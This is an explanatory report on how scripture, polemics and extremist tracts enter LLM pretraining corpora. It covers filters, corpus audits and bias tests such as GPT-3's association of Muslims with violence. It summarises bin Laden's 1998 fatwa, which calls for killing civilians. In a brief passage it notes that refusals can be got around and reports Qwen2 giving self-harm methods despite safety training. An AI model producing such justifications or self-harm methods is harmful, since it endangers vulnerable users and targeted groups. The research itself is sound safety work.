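# Religious and extremist texts in pretraining data: effects on the safety and fairness of language models

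## What the texts are, how they enter a model, and what counts as justifying harm

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first pretrained. Developers gather a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the model until it predicts each next piece of text well. These collections include scripture, sermons and religious commentary, as well as attacks on religions, hate speech and propaganda from violent movements. One question for AI safety is whether such text makes a model more likely to present harming people as justified. Another is what developers lose by removing it. A model trained without extremist arguments may be poor at recognising them, and an inaccurate filter may remove the religious writing of some communities while leaving that of others.

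Here, "religious text" means a tradition's scripture, commentary, sermons and devotional writing. A polemic attacks a religion, its followers or a rival doctrine, but doesn't necessarily call for harm. Hate speech abuses or threatens people because of the group they belong to. Extremist text promotes hostile action against an out-group, or the use of violence to take away other people's rights.

Researchers define extremist text differently. *Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of extremist speech in training data, compared three definitions, including the UK Government's, which prioritises threats to rights and democracy. A model classified texts using the UK definition, and the researchers checked ten that it had labelled extremist. Five were extremist, mostly right-wing, and only one of those openly called for violence. The other five included a news article about a violent extremist group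 and a text opposing extremism. Ten texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistakes show how a model can confuse extremist writing with writing about extremism, which shares most of its vocabulary.

### One passage in four settings

The fifth verse of the Quran's ninth chapter, often called the Sword Verse, contains a command to kill, but a reader who sees it in context also sees its limits. The verse tells believers to kill the polytheists wherever they find them once the sacred months have passed, but to let them go if they repent, pray and give alms. The verse before it exempts polytheists who have kept their treaties, and the verse after it requires safe conduct for any polytheist who asks for protection.

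The verse also appears in commentaries, where scholars disagree about whom it applies to. The classical commentators al-Baydawi and al-Alusi applied it to the pagan Arabs who had broken their peace treaties and made war on the Muslims. Muhammad Abdel Haleem, a modern translator of the Quran, reaches a similar reading from the surrounding passage, which mentions the misdeeds of those enemies at least eight times. Others read the verse far more widely. The jurist al-Shafi'i extended it to adult male disbelievers who had no covenant of protection, and the medieval scholar Ibn Taymiyya took it as an obligation to wage jihad against everyone. Including a lot of commentary in a corpus therefore doesn't guarantee many restrained readings.

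In a polemic, a critic of Islam quotes only the first half of the verse as proof that the religion promotes violence. The critic condemns the killing, but the reader takes away a claim about Muslims.

The fourth setting is the extremist tract. *Osama bin Laden* (2012), a chapter on the al-Qaeda leader's use of the Quran, describes how he quoted the first half of the verse to young Muslims in his 1996 declaration of war and left out the clause on repentance. Bin-Ladin, al-Zawahiri and colleagues (1998) opened *Text of Fatwa Urging Jihad Against Americans* with the same half-verse. After listing grievances, among them American troops in Arabia and the devastation of Iraq, they called these a declaration of war on God. They cited medieval jurists for the view that defensive jihad is a duty for every individual Muslim. They then ruled that Muslims must kill Americans and their allies, including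 civilians, and cited further verses to justify the ruling.

The critic and the extremist cut the verse at the same point, for opposite reasons. A program that learns only which words follow which would learn the same thing about the verse from both, but different things from the sentences around it.

A justification for violence also doesn't need a violent verse. The body of bin Laden's 1996 declaration rests on three passages about duty to God that contain no call to fight. The paper *Osama bin Laden* says these passages take on a militant sense through commentaries, familiar to bin Laden, that equated this duty with jihad. A developer who deleted every violent verse from a corpus would leave that part of his argument intact.

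A second case comes from the Hebrew Bible, which Christians also hold as scripture. In 1 Samuel 15, God commands King Saul to destroy the Amalekites, an enemy people, including their infants. Maimonides, the medieval codifier of Jewish law, counted the destruction of Amalek among the commandments, but many authorities, including Maimonides, ruled that no individual could carry it out. He also held that the Jewish people must first offer the Amalekites peace terms. Most contemporary rabbis hold that the command has lapsed, since ancient deportations mixed the nations and nobody can now identify an Amalekite. A polemicist against Judaism or Christianity can quote the command alone as evidence of what believers are like. Extremists have also used it. In 1980 the Israeli rabbi Israel Hess published an article titled "Genocide: A Commandment of the Torah" in which, by the writer Karen Armstrong's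 account, he argued that the Palestinians deserved the fate of the Amalekites. Christian extremists have called Native Americans, Catholics, Protestants and Tutsis Amalekites.

The same scriptures also contain passages that urge peace. Quran 60:8 commends kindness and justice toward people who have not fought the believers over religion, Isaiah looks forward to nations that no longer learn war, and in Matthew's gospel Jesus tells his followers to love their enemies. *Abrahamic Alternatives to War*, a United States Institute of Peace report by Susan Thistlethwaite and Glen Stassen, came out of a 2007 conference of eight Muslim, six Jewish and eight Christian scholar-leaders. Thistlethwaite and Stassen found passages that support violence in the sacred texts of all three religions, but also found that the ancient teachings on peace and justice often agree with modern conflict-resolution theory.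 The direction of scripture's overall effect on a model is therefore not obvious, and the result of adding or removing it has to be measured by experiment.

### How the texts reach a model

Web crawlers pick up some of this writing because they copy whatever they find, and researchers deliberately include some of it. In *Modeling the Sacred*, Hutchinson (2024) surveyed research on language processing and found thousands of papers that appear to use religious texts, above all the Bible. The Bible is useful to researchers because it exists in more than 2,000 languages, is translated with great care, is often free to use, and has numbered verses that make it easy to match passages across languages. For many small languages, little else is available in digital form.

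The supply of religious text is therefore uneven across languages and religions, and its share in an English corpus is a poor guide to its share elsewhere. Hutchinson cites an audit of an early version of MADLAD-400, a web corpus, which found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of 498 languages and Jehovah's Witnesses material in 37. The auditors reported no language with a significant amount of Quranic text. Many translations also come from organisations that seek converts, so a model may learn the written form of a small language largely from missionary prose.

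### From corpus to next word

In pretraining, the model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. A model that had learned its corpus perfectly would assign each piece a probability equal to the proportion of times it follows that context in the corpus.

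Now suppose that the corpus pools several sources: encyclopedias, scripture, polemics, extremist tracts and so on. For the ideal model, the probability of a continuation y after a context c is

p(y|c) = Σ P(s|c) p_s(y|c)

where the sum runs over the sources s. The term p_s(y|c) is the probability that source s would continue the context with y. The term P(s|c) is the weight of the source, meaning the probability that a context like this one came from it. By Bayes' rule the weight grows with two things: the share of the corpus that the source makes up, and how typical the context is of that source.

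For example, if extremist text makes up 1 document in 2,000, the odds that a document is extremist are 1 to 1,999 before the model has any context. If the context is 400 times more likely in extremist text than elsewhere, the odds become 400 to 1,999. Extremist text then has a weight of 400/2,399, or about 17%, in the model's prediction, though it makes up only 0.05% of the training documents.

If a context, such as a recipe, is no more likely in extremist text than elsewhere, the weight stays at 0.05% or below. If it is 2,000 times more likely there, the weight reaches one half. Rare text can therefore matter a good deal, but mostly in contexts that match it. If developers delete nine tenths of the extremist documents, the 17% falls to about 2%, but a context ten times more distinctive of extremist text brings it back to 17%. The weight also rises as the model writes in the manner of the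 tract, because each such sentence joins the context and makes the tract a more likely source for the next one.

To apply the formula to the Sword Verse, suppose the ideal model's context is the first half of the verse. In the corpus, copies of scripture and commentaries that quote the whole verse continue with the repentance clause. The 1998 tract continues with a blessing on the Prophet, and a polemic continues with its accusation. If nine in ten occurrences of the half-verse in the corpus are followed by the rest of the verse, the model produces the repentance clause nine times in ten. If a paragraph about crusader armies comes before the same words, the tract's continuation becomes more likely.

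Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, offer a rough check on the part about context. They took 10,376 snippets from web pages, cut each one where a harmful continuation seemed most likely, and had six base models continue the text. Base models have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. For hate and violence, the average rate of toxic results was about 1% after harmless openings, 7% after a middle group that included openings that merely discussed a harmful subject, and 65% after toxic openings. The direction of these results fits the formula, but 65% is probably too high as a measure of the models' own output, because the researchers graded each toxic opening together with its continuation, and the opening alone could make the result count as toxic.

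Unlike the ideal model, real models are too small to store their corpora, and they blend sources and generalise. The formula therefore omits two possible effects. Training on extremist text might change a model's behaviour in contexts quite unlike that text, and training on condemnations of violence might weaken the tract's influence on the model.

### What a filter would do to the four settings

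A pretraining filter is any rule or classifier that removes documents, sentences or smaller pieces from a corpus before training. Developers use four main kinds. A word list removes pages that contain listed terms, usually obscenities and slurs. A domain blocklist removes whole websites by address. A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for rudeness, hate or threat, and the developer discards anything above a threshold. A quality filter keeps text that resembles a reference collection, such as encyclopedia articles or published books, and discards the rest.

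The table applies each of them to the Sword Verse. Its entries are inferences from how the filters work, and actual outcomes would vary with thresholds and lists.

| Filter | Scripture | Commentary that limits the verse | Polemic | Extremist tract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it unless it contains slurs | Keeps it unless it contains slurs |
| Blocked domains | Keeps it | Keeps it | Depends on the website | Removes it from the group's own site, keeps copies elsewhere |
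| Toxicity classifier | May remove the violent lines | May remove it for the quotation | Removes it if abusive | May miss the formal passages |
| Similarity to "quality" text | Keeps edited translations | Keeps scholarly prose, may drop informal sermons | Keeps books, drops most forum posts | May keep a well-edited translation |

None of the four removes the tract and keeps the commentary, which is presumably what a cautious developer would want. The blocklist comes closest, but it can miss copies on reputable sites. An English translation of the 1998 tract, made for the US government, is in the National Security Archive, a respectable collection of declassified documents at George Washington University, and no list of extremist websites would include that address.

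Word lists may filter out pornography more effectively than hateful or violent text. Mendu and colleagues labelled a million pages each from Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered copy of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, whose makers had applied a word list among other filters. Toxic sexual content made up 2.2% of pages in Common Crawl, 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb. Toxic hate and violence made up 0.2% in Common Crawl and 0.3% in the other two. The corpora differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the word list, but the pattern is what one would expect if pornography has a more distinctive vocabulary than arguments for violence do.

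Most toxicity classifiers grade a sentence or a short comment, which makes them hard to apply to long texts. To run Perspective API, a widely used classifier from Google, on whole web pages, Mendu and colleagues cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and gave the page the score of its most toxic piece. Under this rule, a fifty-page commentary that quotes the Sword Verse once, to limit its scope, can get the same score as the verse alone. On 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand, Perspective API found only 51% of the toxic pages, and 80% of the pages it flagged were toxic.

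Mendu and colleagues tried to build the missing distinction into their labels. "Topical" text, such as news reports on extremists or criticism of violent ideologies, discusses a harmful subject, while "toxic" text, such as an endorsement of terrorism, promotes the harm. A filter that removed only toxic text would keep the limiting commentary and remove the tract. Scripture has no clear place in this scheme, because the Sword Verse is a command but a printed Quran is not a call to arms. The distinction was hardest to apply in hate and violence, the category that matters most for extremist text. Given the researchers' instructions, GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, caught 79% of toxic pages overall but only 61% in that category, where 27% of the pages it flagged were false alarms. The researchers traced much of the difficulty to pages that report a hateful act or statement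 without endorsing it.

### Five outcomes that studies measure

Studies in this area use many tests, but most of these tests do not measure how readily a model justifies harm. Their outcomes fall into five groups.

- Toxic wording is the presence of insults, slurs, threats or obscenity in what the model writes. Researchers usually grade it with a toxicity classifier.
- Linking a group with violence means that the model brings up violent acts more often for one group than for another, for example when it completes otherwise identical sentences about Muslims and about Buddhists.
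- Moral judgement of acts is the model's answer when a researcher describes an act and asks whether it is wrong.
- Justifying harm means presenting harm to people as right, permitted or deserved.
- Dangerous knowledge is accurate information that would help someone cause harm, such as how to make a weapon.

One of these can change without another changing. The central ruling of the 1998 tract is an extreme justification of harm, but it is written in sober legal prose and contains no slurs. A model that learned to write such sentences might score well on a test of toxic wording, while a model that swears at its users but never excuses violence would score badly. The polemic ties Muslims to violence and condemns the violence, so a model that absorbed a great deal of it could become more prejudiced without becoming more willing to defend a killing. Moral judgement is less closely tied to justification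 than it seems, since a model may answer that killing civilians is wrong and still write a persuasive sermon in favour of it when asked. Dangerous knowledge is the least related to justification, since the 1998 tract contains no technical instruction.

Justification is also the hardest of the five to score. Few people would say that a model justifies a massacre when it recites 1 Samuel 15, in which God commands one, on request. A model that applies the passage to living people in its own voice clearly does justify harm. Careful graders could disagree about the cases in between, such as summaries of an extremist's reasoning, villains' speeches in fiction and debate exercises. The rate of justification a study reports therefore depends heavily on how its graders classify such answers.

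A distinction between knowledge and disposition underlies the five outcomes. Knowledge is what a model can produce or recognise when the context calls for it, and disposition is what it tends to produce across ordinary contexts. In the formula, knowledge of extremist argument corresponds to p_s(y|c), a good internal model of how the tract continues. Disposition corresponds to P(s|c), the weight that this kind of continuation receives when the user has asked about something else. A content moderator needs a model with the knowledge but not the disposition. The argument for filtering is strongest if the training that teaches a model the tract also makes it more disposed to produce such text. If later training can hold the weight near zero while preserving the knowledge, filtering sacrifices useful knowledge unnecessarily. The formula treats knowledge and disposition as separate by definition,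 so it cannot show whether they can be separated in real models.

Later training is also the reason to judge base models and finished assistants separately. A base model continues text, so it will probably continue a half-written extremist sermon with more of the same, which is evidence more about the corpus than about any settled tendency in the model. Post-training, in which developers train the base model further on example answers or human preferences, turns it into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them. If two base models clearly behave differently because of their pretraining data, identical post-training may remove the difference, or may only hide it until a user finds a prompt that gets around the refusals. Mendu and colleagues show that Qwen2 answered a question about self-harm with usable methods despite its safety training. Their 65% figure for toxic openings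 comes only from base models, so it does not measure how often a chatbot would endorse hatred. The cleanest way to test a corpus is to train two models that differ only in their pretraining data, give both the same post-training, and measure the outcome before and after it.

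## How much religious and extremist text the training corpora hold

How much such text can influence a model depends partly on how much of it the corpus contains, which outsiders can rarely find out because AI companies publish little about their pretraining data. *Dolma* (2024), which introduced an open corpus of the same name, surveyed what the makers of well-known models had disclosed. The researchers wrote that they knew "next to nothing" about the data behind Claude, Anthropic's assistant. For Llama 2, which Meta released openly, they could only infer that the company had not filtered for toxicity and had left the problem to later training.

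Auditors therefore tend to work on open corpora. Dolma holds about 3 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) of English text. Most of it comes from Common Crawl and C4, which many developers use, so counts in Dolma probably indicate roughly what other models have trained on.

### Extremist text in Dolma

The most direct count is in *Beyond the pale*, by Dmitry Nikolaev and Ashley Mattheis. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma and asked language models whether each one was extremist, yes or no, under three definitions. The UK Government's definition focuses on rights and democracy. J. M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group cannot succeed or survive without hostile action against another group, which can range from verbal attacks to genocide. The terrorism scholar Alex Schmid lists traits of extremist movements, such as intolerance,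 authoritarianism and a preference for violence over persuasion, and includes religious fundamentalists alongside the far left and far right.

Four models did the first sorting. To test consistency, each model also received a prompt that combined the three definitions. A model that does the task correctly should flag more documents under the combined prompt than under any single definition. Llama 3.3 failed this test, flagging 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone and 1,262 under all three together. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, then rechecked every flagged document against the combined definition.

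| Model | Flagged under the combined definition | Confirmed by GPT-4o mini | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,262 | 280 | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 986 | 274 | 28% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 526 | 241 | 46% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 390 | 217 | 56% |

The first-round counts differ by a factor of three, but the confirmed counts are much closer together. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because one model did all the rechecking, so any mistake it makes consistently will appear in all four rows.

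Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, then read thirty of the documents that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition. She counted a text as extremist if it contained known extremist narratives, promoted extremist figures or repeated extremist conspiracy theories.

| What the text was | UK | Berger | Schmid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
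| Hate speech without extremist narratives | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Text that makes extreme beliefs seem normal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| News about extremism or terrorism | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Violent or highly partisan, but not extremist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Unclear without knowledge of local politics | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Unproblematic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Of the ten extremist texts, nine were right-wing and one was left-wing. Two of the right-wing texts called openly for violence. The choice of definition matters when building a filter this way. Berger's definition picked up more hate speech than anything else (four of ten texts), while Schmid's picked up three political texts from outside Europe and North America that Mattheis could not classify without more context. With only ten texts per definition, these differences could partly be due to chance.

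None of the thirty texts contained jihadist narratives, and only one, a news story, was about jihadist terrorism. Nikolaev and Mattheis offer two explanations. The first is that internet platforms remove jihadist material more strictly than other kinds, because the official lists of terrorist organisations they follow focus largely on jihadist groups. Less of it would then stay online for a crawler to copy. The second is that the absence reflects which websites happened to be in this corpus.

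Language may also be a factor, since Dolma is in English and jihadist groups publish much of their writing in Arabic. Chance may be another. If one in twenty of the confirmed documents were jihadist, a random thirty would still contain none about a fifth of the time. That share would mean roughly ten jihadist documents in the sample of 200,000, or about a quarter of a million in the 5 billion Dolma documents that are not computer code. The result is good evidence that right-wing extremist text outnumbers jihadist text in Dolma, but it doesn't show that jihadist text is absent. If jihadist text is scarce, a model trained on Dolma would learn the jihadist reading of the Sword Verse mostly second-hand, from news reports, scholarship and polemics.

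### How firm the estimate is

Extremist text and hate speech made up 16 of the 30 texts. Nikolaev and Mattheis assumed that these two kinds made up about half of the confirmed documents in the whole sample. That gives roughly 100 such documents in 200,000, or 1 in 2,000, the rate used in the earlier worked example of source weights. At that rate, Dolma's 5 billion documents would include about 2.5 million of them. If the researchers overcounted tenfold, the total would still be 250,000.

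The weakest part of this estimate is the sample of thirty documents. With 16 of the 30 extremist or hateful, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 36% to 70%. That would mean between 78 and 152 of the 217 documents that Gemma flagged and GPT-4o mini confirmed, which scales up to between 2 million and 3.8 million documents in Dolma. Even this range is approximate, because the interval assumes a simple random sample of the 217, and Mattheis instead read ten documents from each definition's list.

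The figure also depends on what one counts. Ten of the thirty were extremist text, which implies about 1.8 million such documents in Dolma. Two of the thirty openly called for violence, which implies about 14 documents in the sample, or 1 in 14,000, though the interval is very wide, from 4 documents to 46. This narrowest count is probably the closest to text that justifies harm, although a tract can defend violence without calling for it. In the earlier example, a context 400 times more likely in extremist text than elsewhere gave that text a weight of 17% in the model's prediction. At a rate of 1 in 14,000, the weight would be about 3%.

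These figures all leave out extremist documents that the models missed. Nikolaev and Mattheis did not check the rejected documents, because extremist text is so rare that a small random sample would contain almost none. Gemma rejected about 199,600 documents under the combined definition. If 1 in 2,000 of those were extremist or hateful, the estimate would double, and an expert would have to read about 6,000 rejected documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

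GPT-4o mini confirmed 280 documents from Llama's list and only 217 from Gemma's, so Gemma must have missed at least 63 that GPT-4o mini confirmed. The researchers call their figure a lower bound because of these missed documents. But the figure also assumes that half of the confirmed documents are harmful, and that share could be too high.

### Web addresses as a screen

Developers often block whole websites, but Nikolaev and Mattheis found that addresses mostly would not have identified the harmful documents in advance. Every document that Mattheis had coded as extremist or hateful came from a different domain. The most openly extremist sites, including two white nationalist ones, each supplied only one of the 200,000 documents. Other harmful documents came from sites that few developers would want to block entirely, including an email newsletter host, a satirical encyclopedia, a traditionalist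 Catholic media platform and an investigative archive of leaked chats from extremist groups. Much of the harmful text was reader comments on message boards and information sites.

A blocklist would have helped keep out Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment. The researchers already knew that Dolma contained it and looked it up separately. The forum supplied five documents, more than any of the other sites.

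The Washington Post (2023) had earlier found the same forum in C4. Its reporters worked with the Allen Institute for AI to rank about 10 million of the corpus's websites by how much text each supplied. Stormfront, a white supremacist site, ranked 27,505th and Kiwi Farms 378,986th. Willison (2023), a software developer, found that his own blog ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001% of the total. Stormfront must therefore have supplied at least that many tokens, and Kiwi Farms at most that many.

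The Post's reporters found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, even though the word is on the list that Google used to filter the dataset.

### Text about harm and text that promotes it

Extremist documents make up a small part of a corpus's text about violence. Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft audited Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and by their figures between 1 in 500 and 1 in 330 pages promote hate or violence. This is several times the rate in *Beyond the pale*, though differing definitions probably explain much of the gap. The Microsoft category includes targeted harassment and the promotion of racial hatred as well as support for terrorism.

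It also leaves out some extremist text. Political radicalisation falls under a separate category, ideological harm, along with health disinformation and pseudoscience, so neither category measures extremist text alone. The labeller's known error rates can't be used to correct the percentages, because those rates come from 491 hand-labelled pages that the researchers chose to be rich in harmful and borderline material. A random web page is much easier to judge.

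Pages that discuss hate or violence without promoting it were far more common. They made up 1.2% of Common Crawl, 2.8% of C4 and 3.5% of FineWeb. Common Crawl had about six of these pages for each page that promoted hate or violence, C4 had about nine and FineWeb about twelve. Mendu and colleagues attribute the difference between the corpora to quality filters, which remove many shopping pages, so that news, law and health pages make up more of what is left. A developer who filters for quality may therefore unintentionally increase the share of text about violence.

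That is not obviously bad. By the mixture formula, when a user brings up terrorism in neutral language, the context is more typical of journalism and scholarship than of propaganda, and the model is more likely to continue in a journalistic or scholarly way if the corpus contains more such text. The ratios are rough, however, because many of the labelling model's mistakes were in telling these two kinds of text apart.

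Pages that report violence without endorsing it can still contain arguments for it. One of the thirty texts in *Beyond the pale* is a news story about Afghan clerics who demanded the death of a man for converting to Christianity. Mattheis coded it as news, and nothing in it endorses the clerics. But it includes the claim that Islamic law prescribes death for leaving the faith, and it quotes a cleric threatening violence if the government does not put the man on trial. A filter that removed every extremist document in Dolma would keep this story.

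### Religious text

Three counts of religious text come from corpora that developers used between about 2014 and 2023. Newer models train on different, larger collections, so these counts are best treated as historical.

In its analysis of C4, the Washington Post reported that community sites supplied about 5% of the text its reporters could categorise. Religion dominated this group, so religious sites supplied somewhat less than 5%. That figure leaves out religious writing on general sites, such as encyclopedia articles about scripture or sermons on personal blogs. The reporters also could not categorise about a third of the websites.

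Even so, the corpora hold far more religious text than extremist text. The 5 per cent share for religious text is a hundred times the 1 in 2,000 that Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated for extremist text. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a share of tokens in C4 and the other a share of documents in Dolma, but no plausible correction would close the gap. If ordinary religious writing had even a slight effect on how a model reasons about harm, its volume could make that effect important.

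Fourteen of the twenty largest religious sites in C4 were Christian. Two were Jewish, one was Muslim, one Mormon and one Jehovah's Witness, and one celebrated all religions. The largest Christian site was Grace to You, which belongs to an evangelical megachurch in California. Among the ten largest, Bible Hub publishes scripture, but most of the others publish sermons, commentary or opinion. Most of what a model trained on C4 learns about the Bible would therefore come from writing about it rather than from scripture.

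The highest-ranked Jewish site, an online magazine, ran an article in December 2022 that blamed the rise of antisemitism in the United States partly on "fundamentalist Islam" and partly on African Americans influenced by Black Lives Matter. The article is not in C4, which was built from an April 2019 crawl, but it suggests that a tally of religious sites will include some polemic.

Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined BookCorpus, a collection of free self-published books used to train Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models. They had no record of the original books' religious subjects, so they counted subjects in two related collections. One was BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 replica that became part of the Pile, an open training corpus. The other was a catalogue of 411,826 books on Smashwords, the website that supplied both versions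 of BookCorpus.

| Subject | Smashwords catalogue | BookCorpusOpen |
|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 2,671 | 154 |
| Islam | 1,305 | 229 |
| Buddhism | 512 | 32 |
| Judaism | 371 | 18 |
| Hinduism | 261 | 12 |
| Atheism | 175 | 18 |
| Sikhism | 15 | 0 |

Smashwords had twice as many books about Christianity as about Islam, but a replica of BookCorpus, which was drawn from Smashwords, had 50% more books about Islam than about Christianity. BookCorpus and its replica included only free books above a minimum length. Selection rules unrelated to religion can therefore give a corpus an unintended religious skew.

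The table also doesn't show the views expressed in the books. Bandy and Vincent note that an atheist may have written a book that the catalogue lists under Islam. They also cite a test in which some models trained on BookCorpus wrote more favourably about Christianity than about other religions. Those models had other training data too, and the replica may differ from the original corpus. Still, the number of books about a religion may be a poor guide to how a model will write about it.

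The third count is of single words. *Llama 2* (2023) reports how many documents in Meta's pretraining data mentioned terms from a standard list of identities. Among religions, "Christian" was the most common, followed by "Catholic" and "Jewish". This count is the least informative of the three here, because a prayer, a crime report and a polemic each count as one document that mentions a religion.

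### Where polemics end up

None of these audits counts polemics separately. The closest measure is a religious bias score that *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) applied to parts of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain books and periodicals, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Llama 3.1 scored 2 million passages in nine languages on five dimensions, including religious bias, each from 0 to 3. A passage scores 0 if it only mentions a stereotype objectively, 1 if it implies a bias, 2 if it clearly expresses one, and 3 if it promotes hatred of a group or the superiority of one group over another.

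In general, fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0 for religious bias. Books scored highest, though Arnett and colleagues suggest this may be only because they were more likely to discuss religion. The paper's larger figure, about 12%, comes from a set of passages that the researchers deliberately enriched with toxic text to train a classifier, so it does not measure how common religious bias is in the corpus.

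Both devotional writing and polemics can raise the score. One reason the human annotators gave for scoring a passage 0 on religious bias was that it did not promote beliefs of religious superiority. By that standard, a sermon teaching that only one faith leads to salvation might score above 0, as a pamphlet against Catholics would. The researchers checked the model's scores against only 15 hand-scored passages, too few to settle how it treats such cases.

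*Beyond the pale* has no separate category for polemics either. One of the thirty texts promotes an e-book by a writer from Pakistan who had left Islam. He calls Islam a cult and an imperialistic ideology similar to Nazism, and he urges people to unite against it, but the text contains no call to attack Muslims. It would fit this report's definition of a polemic, but Mattheis coded it as right-wing extremist, while she coded some other texts with anti-Islamic content as hate speech. Both codes are defensible, but a researcher studying whether polemics make a model prejudiced, as distinct from violent, could not use either to count the polemics. Milder attacks on a religion presumably never reached her, because the models would not have flagged them.

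Automatic classifiers can also wrongly score scripture as toxic. Before building their own classifier, Arnett and colleagues tried an existing one on Common Corpus, and it gave high toxicity scores to passages from the Bible. A passage from Deuteronomy scored 0.99. It forbids the Israelites to eat animals that have died naturally or to cook a young goat in its mother's milk, and tells them to eat their tithe of corn, wine and oil before God. The researchers suspect the high score was due to the archaic English, which was unlike anything in the classifier's training data. An audit that relied on this classifier would overcount toxic religious text in a corpus with many old Bibles.

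## How released models treat religious groups and requests to justify violence

Audits count the texts in a corpus, but they can't show what a model learned from them. In tests of released models, researchers give a finished model a prompt and record what it writes. These tests cost little to run and cover the products people use. But a released model is the result of many decisions besides the choice of pretraining text, so it is hard to attribute its responses to that text.

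The best-known early tests used GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. They are still useful because the original GPT-3 was close to a base model, so its output probably reflected its training data more directly than a modern assistant's answers do.

### GPT-3 and the link between Muslims and violence

Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3 write 100 continuations of "Two Muslims walked into a", which sounds like the start of a joke. They counted a continuation as violent if it contained any of 26 words or phrases, such as "shooting", "bomb" or "murder". By this measure, 66 of the 100 were violent. The next highest rate was about 15%, for prompts about Christians. With 100 continuations per group, the sampling error on the figure for Muslims is about ten percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap.

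The weapons and settings varied from one continuation to the next, so GPT-3 was not repeating a few memorised headlines. The association also appeared when the researchers had GPT-3 complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" 100 times, and 23% of the answers were "terrorist" or a related word. When "Jewish" replaced "Muslim", 5% of the answers were "money". The stereotype of Muslims as terrorists was the most frequent one for any of the six religious groups tested.

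Abid and colleagues then tried to weaken the association by putting a compliment before the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working." Across 50 positive adjectives, the share of violent continuations fell from 66% to 46%. With the six most effective adjectives it fell to 20%, still above the rate for Christians with no compliment. Surprisingly, "calm" made little difference, while "hard-working" and "luxurious" worked well. After "luxurious", GPT-3 tended to write about restaurants and money. In terms of the mixture formula, the compliment probably reduced violent continuations by making the context less typical of crime reports and more typical of some other kind of text, without removing the association itself.

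The keyword count is crude. Applied literally, it would class one continuation printed in the paper as violent because two men order "shots of vodka", which contains the keyword "shot". It would miss another in which two men rob a bank and point guns at people, because none of the keywords appears. However, such errors could occur for any religious group, so they are unlikely to account for a gap of fifty points.

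Abid and colleagues did not examine GPT-3's training data, so they could not identify which texts produced the association. News reports are a plausible source, since the corpus audits found far more web pages that discuss violence than pages that promote it. A report that names an attacker's religion can lead a model to connect that religion with violence, even if the report does not defend the attack. If the association came from news reports, deleting every extremist tract would leave most of it in place.

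### The same test after post-training

OpenAI later retrained GPT-3 on human ratings to reduce toxic and biased output, and called the result the Instruct Series. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) repeated the test on this version in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*. They preregistered their experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

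Hemmatian and Varshney also excluded the 27% of violent continuations in which someone other than the character in the prompt committed the violence, and the 16% in which it was unclear whether the act was a crime. If the same proportions applied to the original 66%, and the two kinds did not overlap, about 38% would remain.

Their prompts either named a religion ("Two Muslims walked into a") or used a person's name. The researchers invented some names, such as Ayman Elamin, by combining common first and last names, and took others from celebrities known for something other than violence. The table shows in how many continuations the character committed a violent crime. The totals per religion are based on the assumption that the researchers divided the prompts equally.

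| Prompt | Muslim | Christian | Hindu | Continuations per religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion named | 5 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Common name | 18 | 8 | 4 | 160 |
| Celebrity's name | 9 | 1 | 4 | 160 |

When the prompt named the religion, the rate for Muslims was 2.5%. All five violent continuations were about Muslims, so the bias may have remained, but violent continuations were too rare to measure it well. With common names, the rate for Muslims rose to 11%. Part of that rise probably has nothing to do with Islam, since the rates for Christians and Hindus rose too. A full name followed by "walked into a" looks like the first line of a crime report, whoever the person is. The difference between 18 and 8 is also close to what chance could produce. Pooling all the prompts gives stronger evidence of bias, with 32 violent continuations for Muslims, 9 for Christians and 8 for Hindus.

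The kind of violence also differed by religion. All 13 continuations about terrorism and all 8 about bombs had Muslim characters, whereas armed robbery was spread almost evenly over the three religions. Information about an individual only partly prevented violent continuations. GPT-3 sometimes wrote about a celebrity's real career, but it also wrote about a Muslim journalist carrying a bomb into a hospital in Gaza.

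Retraining therefore seems to have changed what GPT-3 tended to write much more than what it had learned. A separate program could still identify the religion named in the prompt from the continuation, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of at least 0.85. OpenAI had made the violent stereotype rare for the obvious prompt, but a small change to the prompt brought some of it back.

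### Advice on changing religion

Current assistants rarely produce stories like GPT-3's, so researchers look for subtler differences. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 14 religious categories, including atheist and agnostic. In each prompt, a user said they had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. Each model answered 182 prompts, one for every ordered pair of categories, for a total of 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people also scored 28 of the answers, and their scores agreed closely with GPT-5.4's.

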